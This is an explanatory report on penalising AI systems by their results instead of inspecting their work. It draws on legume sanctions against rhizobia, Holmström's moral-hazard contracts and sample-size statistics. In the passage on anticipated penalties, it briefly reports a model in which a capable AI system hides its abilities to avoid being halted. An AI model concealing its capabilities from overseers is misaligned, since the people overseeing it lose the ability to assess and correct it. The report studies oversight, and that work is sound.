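# Sanctioning AI systems by their results instead of inspecting their work

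## What it means to sanction an AI system by its results

To sanction an AI system by its results is to penalise it when its work turns out badly, without judging how it did the work. Legumes such as soybeans and peas offer a biological model. They host soil bacteria called rhizobia in small nodules on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the plant can use, and the plant supplies carbon in return. In effect, the plant adjusts what it supplies according to how much nitrogen it receives. *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, by Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, showed that soybeans penalise rhizobia that deliver no nitrogen. The researchers prevented the bacteria from delivering any by replacing the air with a gas mixture that contained no nitrogen. In the experiments of *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, pea plants could not tell a working strain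 from a useless one until the nodules had formed, so they could not screen their partners beforehand.

Checking a piece of work step by step is different from judging its result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the example of an AI compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. An expert can mark each step right or wrong, or mark only the verdict. Marking every step shows where the reasoning went wrong and catches correct verdicts that rest on a mistake. But it requires someone who knows the law and has time to judge all 12 steps, whereas marking the verdict takes one judgement per case.

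### The main terms

A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the word to people and AI systems, and requires that each side be better off than it would be without the other. Mohseni argues that people can rely on exchange to keep the relationship mutually beneficial only while they have leverage, meaning that AI systems need something from them or that they can penalize the systems heavily enough. Without leverage, the relationship stays mutually beneficial only if the systems are aligned with people, meaning that they give enough weight to human welfare. Where variants (versions of an AI system that people can copy, change or retire) spread faster by keeping more resources for themselves, alignment lasts only while people reliably sanction the misaligned ones.

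Mohseni uses "sanction" for any loss imposed on a misaligned variant, whether by a monitor, a developer who withdraws the variant or a customer who goes elsewhere. This report uses the word slightly more widely, for any loss imposed on a partner because of how it performed. Examples include cutting a system's computing budget, retraining it, retiring it and refusing to pay for it. Biologists include results in the definition. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (Oono, Muller and colleagues, 2020) defines sanctioning as the ability to influence each partner's fitness according to what it contributed. An AI system can also be sanctioned for something other than its results, as when someone reads an agent's logs, dislikes its methods and shuts it down.

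"Punishment" has a narrower meaning in this literature. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, use the word only for cases where the punisher accepts a loss in order to harm a cheat. In the classic definition they start from, the cheat then behaves better towards the punisher. They exclude simply withholding benefits because it is much easier to explain. A legume that cuts off a bad nodule and a customer who cancels a subscription are both closer to withholding benefits.

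An outcome proxy is a measurable result that stands in for the benefit one wants, such as nitrogen delivered, profit earned or cases closed. The two can differ even in the plant's case. Denison and Muller (2022), in *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes*, point out that a strain that fixes more nitrogen is not always better for the plant, because supporting the bacteria takes carbon from it. With AI systems, someone also has to choose the proxy. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of educational advice, which could be scored by the student's later earnings, by autonomy or by civic cohesion. These measures can give different scores. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

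Process evaluation means judging how the work was done, by inspecting its steps, reasons or methods. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes this from judging results with the example of a user who tells an AI system to read each file individually. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the system read the files one by one or passed them all to a batch tool.

Process evaluation requires judging whether steps are correct as well as seeing them. In the formal definitions in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner that gets only outcomes may still see every intermediate step, but it gets no label for whether each step was correct. It can find fault with a step only indirectly, if work containing a bad step there tends to end differently from work containing a good one. So a manager who has an AI agent's complete activity log but looks only at the month's sales is judging by results.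 A checker can also take a middle course and label only some steps, such as every fifth one.

Approval ratings are harder to classify as results. If a person reads a business plan written by an AI system and gives it four stars, the stars can be counted like sales, but they record an opinion of the plan before it has produced any results. Kazeev and Phan want evaluators to judge such a plan by whether the business proves viable, and clinical advice by what happens to patients, using measures fixed in advance. Other checks need hardly any opinion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes things a preset rule can verify, such as the arithmetic of a drug dose, from those that require interpretation, such as whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit.

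### Why inspection is getting harder

Judging AI systems by their results is of interest partly because people can't read a growing share of what these systems produce. There is too much of it, it arrives too fast, or it is too specialised.

The best numbers come from software. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project's queue of proposed code changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. He says this is because making a change now takes much less effort than reviewing it. Large companies have the same problem. At Meta, the amount of code per change rose 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026). Each developer therefore produced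 roughly three times as much code, while the share of changes that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, which is a reason for some caution.

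AI systems could do the reviewing, and 47% of the respondents said that their organisations already let coding agents review code they wrote themselves. This may not make the work easier for the people involved. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. Such reviews may also be weak evidence. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with scientific research, warns that repeated agreement between models is not independent confirmation.

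Peer review in science shows what can happen when the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if anyone can submit material easily and review capacity grows slowly, review eventually becomes nominal, with reviewers signing off on work they haven't read. It cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references that reviewers had let through.

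Sometimes the work is too long for anyone to follow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for some 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They then spent 17 hours putting their solution into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. No person could have supervised all the agents' false starts, but nobody had to, because the computer could check the finished proof.

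The remaining obstacle is a lack of expertise. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons, said they could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand. Kazeev and Phan note that raters who lack the expertise to judge an answer rely on its fluency, confidence and length instead, so training on their ratings rewards answers that sound right.

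Many results, such as whether a patient recovers, remain visible even when nobody inspects the work. A shop owner who can't read code can still see that the checkout page is down. But the decline of inspection should not be overstated. Lamb knows of no valuable production system that AI agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review, and still sees plenty of AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem.

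### How a penalty can change what an AI system does

If the results are poor, something has to connect the penalty to future behaviour. This can happen in three ways, which differ in what bears the loss.

In a **training update**, the developer turns the result into a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever led to low scores less likely. The same model continues in altered form. "Penalty" is a slightly odd word for this, because the low score is only an input to a calculation. The update doesn't require the model to expect, remember or mind the score. Lo and Zhao call the evolutionary counterpart Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life, because each generation learns and passes on the improved behaviour.

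**Selection among variants.** The developer leaves each variant unchanged but adjusts how many copies of it run, giving good performers more copies and poor ones fewer or none. Cutting a variant's copies reduces everything it does, including what it did well. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage's share of the next generation is its present share times its own growth, divided by the average growth of the population. Suppose one of 100 running copies belongs to a variant that scores twice as well as the rest, and the developer allocates copies in proportion to score. The better variant's odds double each round, rising from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when it holds just over half the population. Starting from one copy in a million, it would take twenty rounds to reach that point, and if no such variant existed, selection alone could never produce it. This is why Lo and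 Zhao find that pure selection can take arbitrarily long when good behaviour is rare at first, while inherited learning does not have this delay.

Selection doesn't require foresight either. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages that multiply through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. After a failure that hits many copies at once, people may choose to restore the systems that served them well. Helpful behaviour can then spread even if no system reasons about human welfare or intends to be copied. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce, much as farmers did with livestock.

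A plant's sanctions change bacteria by selection alone. A bacterium in a starved nodule leaves fewer descendants, but it does not learn to fix more nitrogen. Denison and Muller describe how this can, over time, shift which strains are common in the soil where later crops grow. AI developers can also select among models, but they can alter an individual model too, and in practice they often do both. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful changes for later generations.

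**Pressure on the developer or seller.** A company loses customers, or a court orders it to pay for harm. This doesn't change the model itself. The model's behaviour changes only if the company acts, usually by retraining or withdrawing it, so this route normally ends in one of the other two. Regulators can force the company to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists interventions that include ordering a system's retraining, restricting or withdrawing its approval, and requiring changes in the organisation that runs it.

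A firm that expects to lose money over a bad product has a reason to fix it before the sale, even if the AI system knows nothing about the penalty. The firm's foresight isn't strictly necessary either, since a seller who never learns may eventually run out of money. Still, penalties may not improve people's conduct. In several of the two-player experiments that Raihani and Bshary review, punishment had no additional effect on cheats once the researchers accounted for whether the partner had cooperated. Individuals playing for small sums are in a very different position from a software company facing a lawsuit, but the results are a reason not to take the effect of penalties for granted. Customers also penalise what they dislike, which may not be what harms them. Kazeev and Phan expect users to drop an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch.

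None of these routes requires the AI system to anticipate the penalty. A system that does anticipate it may behave differently, and not necessarily better. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable system that expects people to halt it if they learn how capable it is will hide its ability if hiding it is easy enough, whether or not the system is aligned.

### Results that are noisy, late or rare

All three routes start from a result, and everyday results are often less convenient than a plant's nitrogen supply.

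Some results are noisy. Suppose a shop owner has an AI system write the weekly promotional email and watches the sales figures. If sales drop one week, the email may have been dull, or it may have rained while the shop across the road had a sale.

Some results arrive long after the system is first used. A student might start using an AI tutor in September and sit the exam in June. By then the developer may have replaced the model behind the tutor, perhaps more than once, so the grade would partly reflect tutoring by models no longer in use.

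Some errors are also rare. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about medicines and misses a dangerous drug interaction once in every 50,000 conversations. At 100 conversations a day, the first miss would come after about 500 days, on average. Until then, the chatbot's record on drug interactions would be the same as that of a chatbot that never misses one.

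## How legumes sanction bacteria by the nitrogen they deliver

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. Bacteria called rhizobia can turn this gas into ammonia, which biologists call fixing nitrogen. This takes a lot of energy, about 16 molecules of ATP (the compound in which cells carry energy) for every molecule of nitrogen gas. The plant supplies the energy as carbon compounds made by photosynthesis. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this exchange continues until the plant has the nitrogen it needs. The nodule then breaks down, and the bacteria that can still live independently presumably return to the soil.

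A place in a nodule is valuable to a bacterium because a single cell that infects a root can have many millions of descendants within a few weeks (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*). In peas, some of these descendants swell into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen but can no longer live outside the nodule. The rest stay small and fix nothing, but they can return to the soil and infect other roots, so the strain's long-term success depends on them.

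Bacteria that use energy to fix nitrogen have less left for reproducing. A plant usually hosts several strains at once, so a strain that fixes less still benefits from the nitrogen the others deliver. Klein (2022), in *Evolution of manipulative microbial behaviors*, calls this a free-rider problem. Suppose ten strains share a plant equally, and one of them stops fixing nitrogen and produces 20% more offspring from the same carbon. The plant gets 10% less nitrogen, grows a little less, and supplies every nodule with, say, 5% less carbon. The free-riding strain then has 14% more offspring than before, and each of the other nine has 5% fewer. Mutants that stop fixing nitrogen also have many chances to arise. Chen and colleagues point out that plants usually have one generation a year, while bacteria can divide every few hours.

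In 2002, West, Kiers and colleagues proposed an explanation of why bacteria fix nitrogen anyway, in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* and a companion paper. Fixing nitrogen benefits the bacteria if plants supply more resources to the nodules that fix more. In the example, suppose the plant cuts the free-riding strain's carbon by a fraction *s*, and the strain gets a fraction *g* more offspring from each unit of carbon. Free-riding leaves the strain with fewer offspring when (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) is less than 1, so *s* has to be greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). If *g* is 20%, the plant has to cut the carbon by more than a sixth.

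In the model of West and colleagues, sanctions also increase the fitness of the individual plant that applies them, because the plant can send carbon withheld from a poor nodule to a better one. Any improvement in the bacteria that later plants encounter is a side effect. But such models assume that plants consistently penalise even moderately inferior strains when the soil contains other nitrogen, and Oono and colleagues noted in 2020 that there were few reports of plants doing so.

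### Stopping good bacteria from fixing nitrogen

To test whether plants respond to the nitrogen itself, researchers need bacteria that deliver none but are otherwise the same as good ones. In 2003, Kiers and colleagues did this with soybeans by replacing normal air with a mixture of oxygen and argon, an inert gas. The mixture contained no nitrogen, so a normally good strain could not fix any.

The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole plants, in half of a root system and in single nodules. A whole plant without nitrogen grows poorly, and its bacteria might do badly for that reason alone. If half of the roots are in normal air and half in argon, the plant's general health can't explain why bacteria do worse in one half than in the other. The single-nodule experiments narrow the comparison to individual nodules. Across the experiments, preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive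 success by about 50%.

The plants may have done this by reducing the oxygen supply. Bacteria in a nodule need oxygen to get energy from carbon compounds, but too much disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so a barrier in the nodule lets in only a little. Kiers and colleagues monitored intact nodules and found signs that the oxygen supply had fallen, though they called this only a possible mechanism. Later work on peas found that the carbon supply also falls. In barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa, Chen and colleagues also found more of the proteins that plants make to defend themselves against disease. A sanction may therefore combine several responses.

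The argon method doesn't reproduce the energy savings of real cheating. Oono and colleagues explain that without nitrogen gas, the enzyme keeps consuming energy but makes hydrogen instead of ammonia. The soybean bacteria therefore failed to deliver nitrogen without saving much energy, so the 50% roughly measures the penalty alone. By the formula above, a strain facing such a penalty would have to double its offspring per unit of carbon to break even.

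### Strains that fix some nitrogen

Oono and colleagues consider strains that fix no nitrogen little or no threat to the evolution of nitrogen fixation, because plants so consistently favour nodules that fix nitrogen over nodules that don't. They worry more about strains that deliver a fair amount of nitrogen but keep some of the energy for themselves.

Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, tested whether the penalty depends on how much nitrogen the bacteria deliver. They varied the concentration of nitrogen gas so that rhizobia fixed about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100% of what they could. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that the penalty is graded. The researchers also gave some plants nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots absorb directly and that farmers use as fertiliser, and reported harsher sanctions. Oono and colleagues describe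 this result a little differently, saying that fitness fell by the same proportion in the better and the worse nodules. If so, the poor fixers would have fewer offspring, but their share of the next generation would stay the same.

These bacteria also saved little by fixing less, so the experiment couldn't show whether a graded penalty is large enough to outweigh what bacteria gain by fixing less. Oono and colleagues therefore used common beans and two strains that showed a trade-off between fixing nitrogen and storing carbon. The natural, mediocre strain stores some of its carbon as a fatty reserve that can help it survive and reproduce. A mutant that cannot make this reserve fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it burns. They divided each plant's roots in two, put one strain on each half, and gave the plants no nitrate, a little or a lot.

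Without nitrate, the efficient strain's nodules weighed 4.3 milligrams on average and the mediocre strain's 3.1, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With the most nitrate, the averages were 1.9 and 1.6 milligrams, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Fertiliser had therefore weakened the sanction, if nodule size is the only measure. But the mediocre strain's reserves had also fallen by about half, from 0.17 to 0.08 picograms per cell, so the bacteria had lost much of what they gained by fixing less nitrogen. Whether the mediocre strain comes out ahead depends on how much a full reserve benefits the bacteria compared with a large nodule, which nobody knows.

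The beans did not clearly treat the mediocre strain worse when a better one was available. Without nitrate, the mediocre strain's nodules were if anything slightly heavier on plants that also hosted the efficient strain (3.1 milligrams) than on plants that hosted only the mediocre one (2.5). Oono and colleagues suggest that the beans, which are poor at obtaining nitrogen through rhizobia, were still short of nitrogen. A plant in that state would gain little by sanctioning a mediocre strain.

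### How peas treat a mediocre strain

Experiments on peas gave clearer results. An Oxford laboratory modelled how a plant should divide its carbon, then tested the predictions with a strain that fixes only part of the normal amount of nitrogen. This strain's nodules grew large and healthy when the plant's only other strain fixed none, but stayed small and white when the other strain fixed nitrogen well. In the second case, the plant had reduced the nodules' carbon supply before any difference in size was visible. Biologists call this conditional sanctioning, because how the plant treats one strain depends on the other strain it hosts.

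Underwood and colleagues, from the same laboratory, looked at what happens inside the nodules. They used three genetically almost identical strains: a full fixer, a partial fixer that delivers about 30% as much nitrogen, and a non-fixer. Each plant received two of the three in equal numbers and no other source of nitrogen. One strain in each pair carried a red fluorescent marker and the other a green one, so the researchers could see which strain occupied a nodule. After 28 days they crushed the largest nodules of each type and counted the cells.

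The partial fixer's nodules contained far fewer bacteroids when the plant also hosted the full fixer than when it also hosted the non-fixer. Its reproductive bacteria were smaller too, which is a sign of starvation. The partial fixer fixed nitrogen at the same rate in both cases, and only the other strain on the plant differed. The full fixer's nodules contained about the same number of bacteroids whichever strain it shared the plant with.

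The sanction takes effect over several weeks. The table combines these results with the laboratory's earlier experiments, which supplied the first and last rows.

| Days after inoculation | Changes in a sanctioned nodule |
|---|---|
| 16 | It is smaller and rounder than an unsanctioned one. |
| 28 | It has fewer bacteroids. The reproductive bacteria are smaller but no less numerous. |
| 35 | The infected plant cells have lost their round shape and retreated from the edge of the nodule. |
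| 42 | Few healthy infected cells remain. Unsanctioned nodules of the partial fixer are also deteriorating by now. |
| 56 | The number of living reproductive bacteria has collapsed. |

The result depends heavily on the date of measurement. On day 28 the non-fixer's nodules contained more reproductive bacteria than the full fixer's, so someone who counted cells only that day would have concluded that cheating benefits the bacteria. The reason for the surplus is unclear, but the reproductive bacteria may live for a while on the remains of dying bacteroids.

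Plants also penalized the partial fixer less than the non-fixer. Even alongside the full fixer, it kept more bacteroids than the non-fixer did. Underwood and colleagues suggest that a nodule that never delivers nitrogen loses support as early as possible, whereas one that delivers a little develops normally until its output falls below that of the other nodules. Differences in timing could then produce a graded penalty, with the worst strains cut off first.

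Peas did not distinguish between strains that shared a nodule. In nodules that contained both the full fixer and the non-fixer, the two had similar numbers of bacteroids, and the plant penalised the whole nodule, but less severely than one that contained only the non-fixer. But in *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024), Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues used a different non-fixing mutant and did find sanctions within shared pea nodules. Other legumes may also distinguish between strains, since Daubech and Remigi found that in *Mimosa pudica* the individual plant cells housing non-fixers degenerated after about 20 days.

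### How the comparison works

If plants compared only neighbouring nodules, a poor strain might escape sanctions by forming its nodules close together. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, tested this by dividing the roots of pea plants between two pots, with the full fixer in one and the partial fixer in the other. The partial fixer's nodules were still smaller, and the result was the same when both pots contained both strains. The plants therefore compare nodules across the whole root system.

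They also tested how small a difference in performance the plants respond to, using a strain that fixes about 67% as much nitrogen as the full fixer. The original partial fixer reached about 43% in these tests, but Underwood and colleagues give 30% for it, so the percentages are approximate. The 67% strain formed smaller nodules beside the full fixer than when alone, but did about as well beside the 43% strain as when alone. The 43% strain did worse beside either of the better strains. The plants could not produce this pattern by applying one fixed threshold for nitrogen fixation.

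This doesn't prove that the plant compares nodules directly. Each nodule might instead have to exceed a threshold that depends on how much nitrogen and carbon the whole plant has. A good strain elsewhere on the roots would improve the plant's nitrogen supply and so raise the threshold for every nodule. The two mechanisms would be hard to tell apart by nodule size.

Plants may also impose no real sanction, with carbon simply flowing to whichever nodules burn the most of it. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so nodules that fix more would draw more carbon automatically. Underwood and Poole consider this inconsistent with earlier experiments, including the one on soybeans in argon. In argon, the enzyme could keep burning energy without producing ammonia, yet the bacteria still did worse. A plant that worked this way would also reward strains that burned carbon on their own reproduction.

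A serious weakness of the comparison is that the penalty shrinks when most of the bacteria are mediocre. Underwood and Poole gave peas the full fixer and the partial fixer in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. The partial fixer's nodules grew larger as it occupied more of them, and they came close to the size of the full fixer's when it dominated the roots. This is probably because a few good nodules can't supply all the nitrogen the plant needs, so it has to keep supporting the mediocre ones. Bacteria that fix nothing might still be penalized when they are common, since those in the soybean experiments did worse even when whole plants were in argon.

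### Screening before infection, and why poor fixers persist

Legumes also select bacteria before any nitrogen is delivered. Their roots release compounds called flavonoids, and compatible rhizobia respond with signalling molecules called Nod factors. The root forms a nodule only if the two signals match. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes this selection of partners from sanctions, which begin once the symbiosis is under way.

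The chemical signals show what kind of bacterium is at the root, but they may be a poor guide to how much nitrogen it will fix. A mutation can make a good strain useless without changing its signals, which is probably why the peas in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* could not screen out the useless strain. The strains in the later pea experiments also differ in little besides fixation. In Underwood and Poole's tests, the partial fixer's share of the nodules almost exactly matched its share of the bacteria they had added. Natural strains differ in many more ways, and Wendlandt and colleagues note that some legumes form more nodules with the better ones. Experiments on near-identical strains help isolate sanctions but probably understate how much control plants have over their partners.

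Researchers don't yet know how a plant senses the nitrogen. Chen and colleagues think the signal probably involves ammonia or something the plant makes from it, such as the amino acid glutamine. Underwood and colleagues suggest proteins that could be involved, but say it is still unclear how the plant detects a single nodule's output and compares it with the overall supply. For now, researchers infer what the plant measures from how it responds.

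Sanctions have also not rid the soil of poor fixers. Denison (2021), in *Legume-imposed selection for more-efficient symbiotic rhizobia*, writes that many nodules contain rhizobia that use a lot of the plant's carbon relative to the nitrogen they fix. Underwood and Poole think part of the reason may be that being common protects a strain. This protection would also hinder farmers who add good bacteria to their fields, because the added bacteria may occupy too few nodules to make a difference.

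Poor partners may also escape sanctions in nodules they share with other strains. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports that between 27 and 100% of alfalfa nodules contained more than one strain, and that a poor partner did well in some of them. Other demands on the plant can also affect sanctions. When aphids attacked the peas that Wendlandt and colleagues were studying, the plants stopped penalising non-fixers within shared nodules but continued to penalise them between nodules. Klein notes that not every legume or experiment shows bacteria doing better when they help the plant more.

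Still, there is evidence that plants can quickly shift the bacterial population in their favour. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment by Batstone and colleagues in which the more beneficial of the starting strains became more common on all five lines of barrel medic, including those less selective about their partners. Sanctions can evidently favour better bacteria without eliminating the worse ones.

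### What makes nitrogen a good signal

Several properties of the nitrogen supply help these sanctions work, and a measure of an AI system's results may lack any of them. The most basic is that nitrogen is the benefit itself. The plant uses the ammonia it receives, so it does not have to predict from some other sign whether the bacteria will be useful. The signal also reflects how much nitrogen the plant needs. When Chen and colleagues gave barrel medic plenty of fertiliser, the plants formed pale nodules like those seen under sanctions, even though they hosted a good strain. But the nitrogen supply does not reflect how much carbon the plant gives the bacteria.

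The nitrogen also arrives early enough for the plant to act on it. In peas, sanctioned nodules were smaller by day 16, but the number of reproductive bacteria did not collapse until some time after day 28. The plant therefore responded while the bacteria could still lose most of what they stood to gain. Because the bacteria deliver nitrogen for weeks, the plant can also withdraw support from a nodule that starts well and then falls behind.

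Each nodule delivers its nitrogen separately, and most contain the descendants of one bacterium, so the loss falls mainly on the strain responsible for the poor result. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* points out that in nodules like those of peas, the reproductive bacteria fix no nitrogen even when they belong to a good strain. A plant that penalised every cell that wasn't fixing nitrogen would therefore destroy the offspring of its best partners. Peas instead support or starve the whole nodule, so the reproductive bacteria share the consequences of how much nitrogen their bacteroid relatives fix.

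A legume that compares its partners with one another can adjust its standard to what is available. A mediocre strain is worth keeping if the others are worse, and the plant need not penalize any one nodule when cold or dark weather slows them all, much as an employer might compare salespeople with one another in a bad year. The drawback is that the standard falls when most of the partners are mediocre.

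Nitrogen is also hard to fake. A bacterium that releases ammonia has delivered the benefit to the plant, and it has no known way to produce the same effect with less effort. Soybeans still sanctioned bacteria that burned carbon without making ammonia, and in peas, sharing a nodule with a good strain only partly protects a strain that doesn't fix nitrogen. Yucca plants have a less reliable signal. They drop flowers that are damaged when moths lay eggs in them, but some moths can lay eggs without causing that damage. Biologists have not yet identified the molecule that legumes respond to, so they can't rule out that some strain of rhizobia has evolved a similar way to avoid sanctions.

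## How many results it takes to tell a good system from a bad one

An AI system's results often come as successes and failures on individual tasks, and luck affects each one. A coding agent may fail because it reasoned badly or because the test server crashed, so penalising it for a single failure may mean penalising it for the crash.

Economists have long studied the same problem in people, under the name moral hazard. It arises when one person (the principal) depends on the work of another (the agent) but cannot see how hard the agent works. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman. His care affects how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down, but the owner sees only how long it actually runs. In the simplest version of the model,

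*x* = *e* + *ε*

where *x* is the result, *e* is the agent's effort and *ε* is chance. The owner observes *x* but neither of its parts.

If the owner pays a fixed wage, the repairman gains nothing by taking care. Paying by the result gives him a reason to take care, but it also makes his income depend on luck. Holmström assumes that the agent is risk-averse, meaning that he would accept a lower average income for a steadier one. The owner must then either pay him extra for bearing the risk or weaken the link between pay and results. In Holmström's numerical example, the agent under the best available contract makes only half the effort that the owner would ask for if effort were visible.

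In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives a formula for contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of the result. The best share is 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*), where *r* measures the agent's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance due to luck in the result and *c* measures how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If *rσ*²*c* equals 1, the agent should get half of each extra unit he produces. If the variance then quadruples, his share should fall to a fifth of each unit.

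The owner can do better by learning something about the luck. Suppose the machine can also break down because of a part that the repairman doesn't maintain. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more, for the same running time, when the failed part was not his responsibility. Holmström's informativeness principle generalises this: a further signal is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about effort that the result does not already contain. A signal *y* is worthless when the probabilities can be split as

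*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) × *h*(*y* | *x*)

because *y* then no longer depends on effort once the owner knows *x*. Insurance provides an example. If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount per burglary and ignore the size of the loss.

A signal can be worth using even if it contains nothing about the agent's work. The test server's crash log shows that the failure was probably bad luck, even though it doesn't describe the coding agent's reasoning. Even a very noisy signal is worth something if it costs nothing to collect and use. Most signals do cost something, though, and the principle doesn't specify how much a signal is worth. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) finds that the gains from greater precision fall towards zero as the incentive problem becomes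 weaker. Collecting the extra signal only after a bad result can save money, an approach Holmström discussed in 1979.

### Counting successes and failures

In Holmström's model, the principal can work out how hard the agent will try under a given contract. People choosing between variants of an AI system usually know less, so they have to infer how good each variant is from its record.

One failure is weak evidence that a system is bad. A system that succeeds 95% of the time fails one task in 20, and one that succeeds 85% of the time fails three in 20, so a failure is three times as likely to come from the worse system. If the worse system succeeds 93% of the time, a failure is only 1.4 times as likely to come from it.

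The number of results needed depends on how often the sanctioner is willing to be wrong. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains the two possible errors. A false positive here means concluding that a system is worse when it is just as good, and a false negative means missing a system that really is worse. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a false negative. The test then has 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time.

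If the sanctioner only wants to know whether one particular system is worse than another, a one-sided test is enough. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study, uses the one-sided formula. With equal numbers of results from each system, it is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of results needed from each system, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% error and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842, so the first term is about 6.18. For success rates of 95% and 93%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The answer is 6.18 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 1,740 results per system.

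The table also gives the approximate chance of detecting the difference if the sanctioner stops after 50 results from each system and keeps the 5% error rate.

| True success rates | Results needed per system | Chance of detecting the difference after 50 results each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 94% | 6,420 | 8% |
| 95% and 93% | 1,740 | 11% |
| 95% and 90% | 340 | 24% |
| 95% and 85% | 108 | 52% |

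Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of results needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, *Statistical primer*, 2018). More results are also needed when the success rates are closer to 50%, because results vary more there. The hospital study needed 229 patients per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, about twice as many as it takes to tell 95% from 85%.

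A customer service system that handles 1,000 conversations a day produces 1,740 results within two days, while a system that writes one grant application a month would need 145 years. A sanctioner can count the results of all copies of a variant together, which is an advantage over judging a human employee. A sanctioner who already knows precisely how well a good system performs needs fewer results, because only one of the two rates is uncertain. Telling a 93% system from a known standard of 95% takes about 820.

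### Acting after 50 results

A company that acts after 50 results will usually fail to detect the 93% system. It might then mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof that the two systems are equally good. As Gan notes, a test that finds no significant difference can't show whether the difference is absent or the sample was too small.

The company could instead skip the test and retire whichever system has succeeded less often. If the true success rates are 95% and 93%, it would retire the better system 26% of the time, and the two would tie 16% of the time. If the rates are 95% and 85%, it would retire the better system only 3% of the time. Fifty results are therefore often enough to remove a clearly bad system when the company must choose between the two, but they are a poor basis for ranking good ones.

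Repeating the judgement increases the risk to good systems. Suppose the company retires any system that fails six or more tasks in a batch of 50. A system that succeeds on 95% of tasks has about a 4% chance of failing that many in each batch. If the company checks a new batch every week, the chance that it retires this system within a year is more than 85%. Testing many variants at once has the same effect. Among 100 variants that are all as good as the standard, a test with a 5% error rate will reject five on average.

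### How much AI agents vary from run to run

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. They tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the test once before and once after a change could easily mistake a random difference of two or three points for progress.

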